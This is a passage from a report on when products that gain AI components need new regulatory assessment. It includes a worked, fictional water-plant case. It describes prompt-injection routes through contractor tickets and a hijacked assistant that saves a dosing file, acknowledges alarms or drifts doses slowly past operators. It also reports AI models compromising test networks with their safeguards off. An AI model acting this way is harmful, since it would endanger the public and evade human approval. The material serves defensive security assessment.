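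The AI Act counts a change as substantial only if it was not "foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. After a substantial change, the provider must have the system assessed again. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans.

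This definition applies to changes in an AI system. If the accounting program had no AI before, its maker creates a new AI system by adding an assistant. The Act requires a conformity assessment only if the new system is high-risk, for instance because it evaluates people's creditworthiness or is a safety component of certain regulated products. An assistant that prepares payments is probably not high-risk. If the maker later sells the same assistant for deciding which private customers deserve credit, its new purpose makes it high-risk, even if the code is unchanged.

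The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety laws already regulate. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact.

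### Minor and major changes under Common Criteria

Common Criteria's rules for keeping certificates valid divide changes into minor and major. A change is minor if its effect on the existing assurance is so small that evaluators don't need to repeat any of their work, and major otherwise. The developer describes the change and its effects in an impact analysis. For a minor change, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version based on that analysis. A major change requires a re-evaluation, in which evaluators can reuse earlier results that still hold. Several minor changes may together amount to a major one.

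If the maker of a certified firewall adds an assistant that can edit the firewall's rules, the change should be classified as major. Outside text can then reach the functions that the certificate covers through the assistant, a new route that the evaluators have not examined.

A certificate may cover only part of what a customer buys, so the maker can avoid a re-evaluation by leaving the assistant out of the evaluated product. The certificate would then either apply only to firewalls with the assistant switched off or depend on an assumption about how the assistant behaves. The first option is honest, but customers could easily overlook the restriction. The second is worse because evaluators accept reasonable assumptions without testing them, and somebody might classify the assistant as just another trusted administrator.

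### What triggers a review

None of the five sets of rules requires a full reassessment just because some code has changed, and none treats a change in a model's behaviour as sufficient by itself. They mostly depend on purpose and risk:

| Rules | Changed code | Changed purpose | Changed risk | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Not by itself | Yes, if major | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety | If it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
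| FedRAMP | Not by itself | Not named | Yes | Only through risk |
| CRA | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, if it affects compliance | Only through compliance |
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | If unplanned and it affects compliance |
| Common Criteria | Yes, at least a short procedure | If it changes the security claims | Yes, through its effect on assurance | Only through assurance |

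Risk is the best of these triggers for an AI component because it can cover everything from a new tool to a new source of text. It is also the easiest to get wrong, since someone has to predict the risk before deciding whether to investigate it, and that person usually works for the company that wants to release the change. For example, the people who added an agent to Cline's build pipeline had looked at its permissions and would probably have reported a small increase in risk.

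A code change is a cruder trigger for a new approval, but a maker can hardly miss it. A sensible internal rule would therefore start from facts that require no prediction, such as whether the release gives the model a new tool, a new source of text or access to new data. SCHUTZWERK recommends a similar check before each release, covering changes to interfaces, data flows, privileges, execution environments and dependencies.

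### When the supplier changes the model

Many products call a model by name through a supplier's service, and the supplier may change which model runs under that name. This can make the product much easier to attack, even though its files and version number stay the same. Google DeepMind found that the same attackers can succeed far more often against one model than against another, so a supplier that diverted requests from a strong model to a cheaper one could weaken the customer's product.

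The FDA's rules assume that the maker decides when a device changes. The monitor's maker is responsible for software it buys as well as software it writes, so it would need a new 510(k) if a different model could significantly affect safety. But if the supplier has already switched models, the changed device is in use before the maker can submit anything. A change control plan does not help, because it allows a new version only after the maker has tested it.

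For a FedRAMP provider, the closest example is adding models to an approved AI service. That is an adaptive change, which the provider could report to agencies up to two weeks later. The provider could hardly call the change a routine fix, because that category covers replacing a faulty component with a corrected one that otherwise works identically, and a new model rarely does. If the new model is much easier to hijack, the change arguably alters the service's risk profile and is therefore transformative. The provider would have to test the model to find this out, and it could not give the required 30 business days' notice of a change it had not planned.

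Under the CRA, whether an update to a remote AI model can be a substantial modification of the product depends on who developed the model. According to SCHUTZWERK, a remote service counts as part of the product if it processes data at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the maker developed the software or was responsible for its development. A maker's own model meets these conditions even if it runs on rented servers, so an update to it can be a substantial modification.

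A general-purpose model from another company is more like the third-party storage service in SCHUTZWERK's example. It is not part of the product, but the maker must still assess it as a dependency. It is doubtful, then, that the supplier's update alone could be a modification of the product. A model that a supplier has adapted to the maker's order falls in between. In all these cases, the maker has to keep its own risk assessment up to date.

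The AI Act deals with this situation more directly, at least for high-risk systems. Its definition refers to the AI system, so replacing the model counts as a change wherever the model runs. The Act's requirements include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the change could be substantial if the new model performs worse on any of them. The Act does not specify how a provider should learn of a change its supplier has not announced.

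Under Common Criteria, an AI model outside the evaluated product belongs to the operating environment. A change in that environment can count as a change to the product, but someone has to report it. Customers are responsible for checking that the assumptions about the environment still hold, and they usually know even less about the model supplier's updates than the product's maker does.

A contract can solve much of this problem. The maker can require the supplier to keep a fixed model version available and to announce its withdrawal early enough to allow time for tests. The maker can also treat the model version as part of the product's configuration and have conventional code switch the assistant off if the service reports a different one. Suppliers retire old models, so this only postpones the change, but it lets the maker complete an assessment first. Small companies that lack the bargaining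 power to get such terms could run an openly available model themselves, which would give them full control over updates but also make them responsible for every fix.

### Frequent reassessment and slow fixes

The argument for frequent reassessment is that the evidence for an AI component can go out of date even if the product doesn't change. A better attacking model may appear, or another company may change a service the product depends on, as GitHub did with its cache. In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The CRA will require regular testing throughout a product's support period. Orrick reports that repeating the same tests will not be enough, and that makers must also check whether new threats call for new ones.

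However, every review takes time, and attackers can use a known flaw while the maker waits for permission to fix it. FedRAMP says its old approval process was one of the main reasons companies built separate government versions of their cloud services. Agencies then had to wait for improvements that other customers already had. Cline removed its vulnerable agent within 30 minutes of Khan's publication, which it could not have done if it had needed to give six weeks' notice.

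The regulators have tried to protect urgent fixes from such delays. The FDA exempts most changes that only strengthen cybersecurity. Under the CRA, an ordinary security update that reduces risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged is generally not substantial. FedRAMP exempts routine patches from notice. In an emergency, it lets providers make even transformative changes immediately if they send the notices and complete the assessment afterwards.

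These exemptions work well for a fix in conventional code. If a maker stops its assistant from displaying outside images, reviewers can see that little else has changed. But makers also reduce prompt injection by retraining the model, and a retrained model may answer ordinary questions differently. In the bedside monitor, a new model that resists injected instructions might also write worse summaries of the night's alarms, so the monitor's maker could not safely claim that the change affected only cybersecurity.

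The maker can fix the security problem quickly without releasing an untested model by handling the two changes separately. It can block the dangerous action in conventional code on the first day, under the exemption for security fixes, and keep the old model until the new one has passed its clinical tests. This requires that the assistant's tools can be switched off one at a time, so the maker has to plan for it before the first approval.

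## A worked re-assessment: adding an AI assistant to a water plant's control system

The water plant in this example is fictional, as are its equipment, staff and figures. The method follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that nine government agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. It covers operational technology (OT), meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

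### The vendor's proposal

The plant treats river water for a town of 60,000 people. It adds chlorine to kill germs, normally 2 milligrams per litre (mg/L). A small industrial computer, called the controller, runs the dosing pumps. Operators set the dose on a control-room screen, and a database called the historian stores the readings from every sensor. All of this equipment is on a control network. Contractors who repair the pumps report their work as tickets through a website on the separate office network.

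The plant approved this control system in 2019. The system's vendor now offers an LLM assistant that would read the sensor history and the contractors' tickets and draft changes to the chlorine dose. If a contractor reported in a ticket that a worn pump was delivering less chlorine than its setting indicates, the assistant might propose a higher setting. The vendor wants to run the assistant on a server in the control network and have it enter each draft in the control software, where an operator would accept it with a click.

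CISA advises owners to first consider whether an established technology would meet the need. Conventional code would be enough for much of this job, since it can compare a pump's setting with a flow meter's reading. But it can't make much use of the tickets, because contractors write them in ordinary sentences. The tickets are therefore the main reason to add the assistant, and they are also the easiest way in for an attacker.

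The guidance states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The vendor replies that the assistant only drafts and the operator decides. That is formally true, but if operators accept every draft, the assistant effectively sets the dose.

### What the 2019 approval assumed

The assessor starts with four assumptions recorded in the old approval. Only a trained operator in the control room can change a dose. The control network accepts no data from the office network. Contractors can post tickets but cannot influence any control function. Sensors may fail, but nobody falsifies their readings.

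The proposal breaks the second and third assumptions because the new server would fetch tickets from the office network and use them to calculate doses. The first holds only formally, since an operator would still click, but a sentence written by a contractor in a ticket could determine the dose. The fourth was always optimistic, and it would matter more with the assistant because an operator who doubts a reading takes a sample by hand, whereas the assistant would just use the reading.

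The assessor looks for unrecorded assumptions by talking to the operators and checking the controller's settings. The controller accepts any dose from 0 to 10 mg/L. Engineers chose the upper limit to disinfect the empty tanks before the plant opened, and nobody lowered it afterwards. The high limit did no harm while trained operators entered every dose, much as Ariane 4's flight path kept a leftover routine harmless. The operators also change the dose only two or three times a day and watch the effect each time, but no setting requires this slow pace.

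### New data flows and trust boundaries

In the 2019 drawings, the main trust boundary lies between the office network and the control network. A ticket stays on the office side, where a maintenance planner reads it. Under the proposal, its text crosses into the control network, joins the sensor readings in a single prompt and influences the dose. The dose changes the water, and sensor readings of that water go into the next prompt, so one bad dose can distort the evidence for the next draft.

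About 40 firms have accounts on the ticket website, so the assessor has to assume that anyone who can steal a password from the least careful firm could have written a ticket.

The drawings also omit a route. Staff sometimes paste sentences from tickets into the historian's comment field to explain an odd reading. The vendor had classed the sensor history as trusted data, but some of it is contractors' text. Exporting only numbers and times would solve this.

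Finally, the model runs on a supplier's cloud service, so everything in the prompt leaves the plant. CISA warns that network diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences have lasting value for attackers. Even brief process readings may stay in a model for a long time if a supplier trains on them.

### Every function the assistant can reach

The vendor lists four tools for the assistant: read the history, read tickets, update tickets and draft a dose. The assessor instead lists everything in the host software that the assistant could use or trigger, including functions that nobody meant to give it.

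| Host function | Who used it in 2019 | Reachable under the proposal | Assessor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensor history | Operators | Yes | Exported numbers only |
| Read tickets | Planners | Yes | Yes |
| Edit or close tickets | Planners | Yes | No |
| Enter a dose | Operators | As a draft | No |
| Acknowledge alarms | Operators | Yes, through its account | No |
| Email the shift report | Operators | Yes, through its account | No |
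| Load a dosing schedule | Engineers | Yes, by saving a file | No |

The alarms and the email are on the list because the vendor planned to run the assistant under an ordinary operator's account, which was the quickest way to install it. The dosing schedule is on the list because the control software checks a shared folder once an hour and loads any schedule it finds, and the assistant would save its reports in the same folder. If the assistant saved a file in the right format, the dose would change without anyone clicking anything. Code editors had the same weakness when they acted automatically on files that an agent could write.

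### STRIDE and ATLAS

STRIDE is a widely used checklist of six types of threat, whose initials form its name. The assessor goes through it at each point where data crosses a trust boundary. These are the results for the path from a ticket to a dose:

| Threat | Meaning | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A stranger posts a ticket with a stolen password |
| Tampering | Changing data or code | Somebody alters sensor readings before the assistant receives them |
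| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | The log names an operator for something the assistant did |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data | A draft contains an image link that carries readings to an outside server |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of long tickets hold up the drafts |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights | The author of a ticket gets to choose the dose |

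STRIDE helps assessors find weak points in any software, but it gives little detail on how someone would attack a model. For that, CISA recommends ATLAS, in which the US non-profit MITRE catalogues attackers' methods against AI systems. Security teams can use it alongside ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional systems.

Prompt injection is the ATLAS method that fits the last row of the table. ATLAS also covers poisoned training data, which is missing from the STRIDE table. If the vendor later retrains the model on drafts that operators accepted, an attacker could post tickets that have no immediate effect but change the model's advice a year later. The assessor therefore adds a condition that nobody may train on the plant's data without a new assessment.

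### If an attacker controls the model

The assessor now stops asking how an attack might succeed and supposes that an attacker chooses every word the model outputs.

A draft of 0 or 10 mg/L would probably make an operator suspicious, but the attacker could avoid drafts by having the assistant save a schedule in the shared folder and then acknowledge the resulting alarm. A patient attacker could also use ordinary drafts. If each eight-hour shift accepted a reduction of 0.1 mg/L with a plausible explanation, the dose would fall from 2.0 to 1.2 mg/L in eight shifts, which is less than three days. In the worst case, the town would drink poorly disinfected water until people fell ill.

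Two protections in the 2019 system might catch this: a low-chlorine alarm, which the assistant could acknowledge, and a weekly laboratory test. The assessor rejects the vendor's version at this point, without having tested the model.

### How capable an attacker to plan for

The old threat model assumes the attacker is a skilled outsider with several weeks to spend and a specific reason to target this plant. Evidence from 2026 makes that assumption hard to defend.

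The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

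*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes important limits to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The systems lacked recent patches, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and entirely on the company's premises, which AISI considers unusual today. But the fictional plant's control network is also small and on site, and nobody watches it for intruders at night.

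The models in that test tried to obtain an administrator's password data, and no physical equipment was involved. Cooling Tower, which The Decoder describes as a simulation of an industrial control system, is a closer match. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network was undefended, and the model started with access to it.

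Real attackers have not got as far. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used Claude and GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, including a municipal water utility. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, the AI identified an interface to industrial equipment as a valuable target without being told to look for one. It then tried and failed to guess passwords, and the intruder never reached the control equipment.

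Other evidence suggests that attackers still have limits. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks the NCSC has seen since September exploit no new kinds of weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones.

However, an approval has to hold for years, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Attackers may not need to get past a commercial model's safeguards either, because anybody can download and run an open-weight model. AISI found that the leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but it adds that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the more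 recent jumps in performance. If the gap holds, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra could be available without safeguards by the middle of 2027.

The assessor therefore plans for an attacker who has a contractor's password and a copy of the assistant to practise on. This attacker can rewrite a ticket hundreds of times using a strong model and can take over any ordinary office computer within a day. The assessor assumes that the attacker cannot enter the building or turn a physical key on the controller, and dates the new threat model so that later readers can tell which evidence it is based on.

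### Keeping the assistant out of the control network

Under the revised design, the control network sends out its sensor readings every 15 minutes over a link that physically cannot carry data back. CISA prefers such push-based designs because they keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route into the control network. The assistant moves to the office network, where CISA expects most LLMs to be, and loses its operator's account and its access to the shared folder.

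An operator reads the draft on an office screen and types the dose into the control software. This takes perhaps a minute, two or three times a day. An attacker who took over the whole office network could forge tickets and drafts but would have no connection to the controller unless another link exists. The assessor has to check for forgotten links, such as a modem that a pump supplier once installed for remote repairs.

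The next step is to reduce the model's privileges to those of the least trusted party whose text it reads, a rule that David C endorses. Contractors can only report repairs, so a model that has read one of their tickets should only be able to report what the ticket says. Contractors also have no right to see the sensor history, so the model that reads their tickets shouldn't receive it. The vendor's design breaks this rule by putting tickets and readings in a single prompt.

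### Design patterns and CaMeL

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of building an agent that follow a similar rule. Once the agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

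In the most restrictive pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. Another pattern removes the user's words from the prompt before the model writes its answer, in case the user is the attacker or has pasted in hostile text. Neither suits the plant, because the hostile text is in the tickets and the assistant has to use their contents.

A third pattern, plan-then-execute, has the model commit to a list of tool calls before it sees any outside data. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this further by having the model write a short program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. The program reads the calendar, passes the entries to a second LLM that has no tools and only tidies the text, and emails the result to the manager. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can still change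 what the email says, but it cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the model wrote the program before the calendar was read.

That remaining gap is a serious problem for the plant. A program could set the steps in advance: read the tickets, read the sensor history, work out a dose, and show the draft. A hostile ticket could then no longer make the assistant acknowledge an alarm, but it could still change the dose in the draft, which is the dangerous part.

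The assessor needs a pattern that also restricts the values. In the dual LLM pattern, a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted text so that the model with tools never sees it. Conventional code passes the results between them, and the model with tools can refer to a result by name without seeing its content. The map-reduce pattern is a simpler special case that fits the plant well. A separate model call reads each ticket and may return only a pump number, a fault code from a list of 30, and the pump's reported output as a percentage.

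Conventional code rejects anything else. It compares the reported output with the flow meter's reading, then calculates a dose with a formula the plant's chemist already uses. No LLM chooses the dose or receives a sensor reading, and the draft is a fixed template with no room for links or images.

An attacker can still submit a ticket that reports a nonexistent fault. But they could always have lied to the maintenance planner, so the assistant adds little to that risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about an agent that collects invoices. With this pattern, a malicious file can at most be counted as an invoice, and the attacker could achieve the same result by sending a real invoice.

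The plant gives up some usefulness in return. If a contractor writes that a new seal smells of solvent, none of the three fields can hold the remark. The model should return the code for "other", and a planner then has to read the ticket. Staff also can't ask the assistant open questions about past repairs. The loss from such restrictions is hard to predict. In the tests by Isbarov and colleagues, restricting tools kept agents in build pipelines from completing one ordinary task in five, but those tasks had little in common with pump repairs, so the plant will have to measure its own loss.

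### Dosing limits in the controller

The engineers replace the old range of 0 to 10 mg/L with one of 1.5 to 2.8 mg/L and allow a change of at most 0.2 mg/L in any eight hours. They program these limits into the controller because an attacker who took over the control-room computer could change the dose and any limits set only in that computer's software.

Suppose a ticket falsely reports that a pump delivers only 70% of its setting. To compensate, the formula divides 2.0 by 0.7, which gives a proposed value of 2.86 mg/L. The flow meter reading should show that the report is false. But even if that check failed and an operator typed in the new value, the controller would reject it.

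A fixed range alone is not enough. After heavy rain, the river carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, so a dose of 1.5 mg/L that is safe in dry weather may be too low. The engineers therefore add a separate analyser to measure the chlorine left in the treated water. If the level falls below a minimum, the controller closes the outlet valve. The storage tank can then supply the town for six hours while the operators find the cause, a pause that is not available to an aircraft's safety monitor.

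Operators sometimes need more than 2.8 mg/L, especially after storms. Two operators can then unlock a wider range with a key on the controller. They work without the assistant until they lock the range again.

CISA also wants every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Any operator at the plant may switch the assistant off without giving a reason. The operators run the plant without it one day a week, because people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails.

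### What an operator's approval is worth

The vendor regards the operator as the main safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that human confirmation works in theory but warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. At three drafts a day, the plant's operators would see about 1,100 a year. A hostile draft might arrive after months of only sensible ones.

Human approval is also useful only if people can check what they are approving, and some of the coding assistants that Wiz tested hid an edit's true target. The plant avoids this problem because the operator types the dose and can see exactly what the controller will receive, but it is harder for the operator to judge whether 2.3 mg/L is the right dose.

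CISA suggests asking for AI outputs that document how the system reached its decision. This helps against accidental errors but could make an attack worse, because a hijacked model would write a convincing explanation for a bad dose. The guidance also suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors, which is a better idea. The plant puts a display next to the control-room screen to show the river's flow, the current dose and the chlorine left in the treated water, all taken directly from the control network. For any change of more than 0.1 mg/L, the operator also tests a sample by hand.

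The plant can measure how often operators catch bad drafts by mixing deliberately bad ones into a simulator exercise. If operators catch 45 out of 50, the assessor can count their approval as a safeguard that stops about 90% of such drafts. That estimate is generous, because the operators know they are in an exercise and a false report that fits the sensor readings well would be harder to spot than most planted ones.

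### The test plan

CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, moving to realistic systems with real hardware, and using the production system only after that. The assessor writes down the pass marks before the first test:

| What to test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Code that checks the fields | Feed it fixed model outputs, including invalid and extreme ones | Rejects every invalid output |
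| Controller limits | Send forbidden doses and rapid changes to a spare controller | Every limit holds |
| Known attacks | Repeat a fixed set of hostile tickets after each change | No new failures |
| Adaptive attacks | Give a strong model 500 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, with full knowledge of the design | No ticket affects anything except its own three fields |
| Ordinary tickets | Process 300 old tickets and compare the fields with a planner's reading | 95% correct |
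| Operators | Mix 50 bad drafts into a simulator exercise | At least 45 caught |
| Fallback | Switch the assistant off during a busy shift | Dose stays within limits |

The first two tests involve only conventional code, so passing them is strong evidence. The adaptive test will almost certainly produce tickets that make the model return a false fault code. The assessor records how often this happens but does not fail the design for it, because the design already accounts for deceptive tickets. After these tests, the assistant runs on live data for a month. Nobody acts on its drafts during that time, and the chemist compares them with the doses that operators chose.

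The vendor objects that much of this is unnecessary because its model resists prompt injection. As evidence, it offers 3,000 hostile tickets, none of which succeeded. By the rule of three, this supports an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate per hostile ticket. If an attacker sends 200 such tickets, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%

Someone with one stolen password could use a script to post 200 tickets in an afternoon. To bring the bound below 1% for 200 tickets, the vendor would have to show a failure rate of at most 0.005% per ticket. That would take about 60,000 test runs without a failure, and the result still wouldn't cover an attacker who adapts.

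Even if operators caught 90% of the bad drafts, independently of whatever had fooled the model, the 18% would fall only to about 2%. That is still far too high if a failure means unsafe water for 60,000 people, so the plant can't rely on just the model and an operator. With the limits and the outlet valve in place, the same failure leads to a wrong draft, and at worst to a dose that is wrong but within the allowed range, or to a few hours on stored water.

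### Monitoring

The plant logs every ticket, model output and draft with the time. CISA recommends identifying the AI system in such logs separately from any user or machine. The separate identity also deals with the repudiation threat in the STRIDE table.

Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. The plant's model has no tools, but an output that the checking code rejects is a similar sign. If five tickets from one account cause rejections in a day, the plant suspends the account and calls the firm.

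A slow attack would leave no rejected outputs. To catch one, the chemist compares each week's drafts with the doses the formula gives without the tickets. A steady difference in one direction needs an explanation. The plant also records how often operators turn down a draft. If they accept every draft for two months, the assistant may be very good, or the operators may have stopped checking. A new round of planted drafts can help the plant tell which.

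CISA advises owners to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems. The plant switches the assistant off automatically if more than 5% of a week's fields are found to be wrong, or if the supplier's service reports a different model version. The plant's incident plan names the person who decides when to switch the assistant back on.

### What triggers a new assessment

Some triggers are changes the plant makes itself, such as giving the assistant a new tool, a new source of text or new data, changing the controller's limits, or adding any connection to the control network. Cutting the night staff from two operators to one is also a trigger, because unlocking the wider range takes two operators. The vendor must announce every new model version in advance and report any sign that the assistant can give improper advice, a duty that CISA recommends putting in the contract.

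Events outside the plant can also trigger a re-assessment. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This is too vague to act on, so the assessor names two events: an open-weight model that solves a network as hard as Zero Energy, and a successful AI-assisted attack on the control system of any water utility. Either would require re-assessing the threat model, the links between the networks and the adaptive tests. The assessor could keep the results of the controller's bench tests.

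The assessor also schedules a review every six months, because attackers' abilities can improve without making the news. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. A few weeks later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten.

### Grounds for refusal

The plant should refuse the assistant if the vendor insists on a permanent connection into the control network, or if the controller is too old to enforce its own limits. It should also refuse if it can't keep enough trained people to run the dosing by hand, because switching the assistant off would then be risky. If nobody can define a range of doses that is safe in combination with the outlet valve, a wrong draft could poison people or leave germs in their water, and no test of the model would be good enough.

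The plant may not need the model at all. The model now returns only a pump number, a fault code and a percentage, and the plant could get the same information from a web form on which contractors choose from lists. A form can't follow hidden instructions and takes almost no work to re-assess. The vendor makes a fair point that contractors pick the first item on any list. It also argues that a form doesn't help with ten years of old tickets.

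The assessor refuses the vendor's original proposal but allows a six-month trial of the restricted version once it has passed its tests. During the trial, half of the contractors will use the form instead. If the form leads to equally good drafts, the plant will drop the assistant. Either way, the plant will keep the new controller limits and the outlet valve, because an operator could mistype 2.3 as 3.2 even without the assistant.
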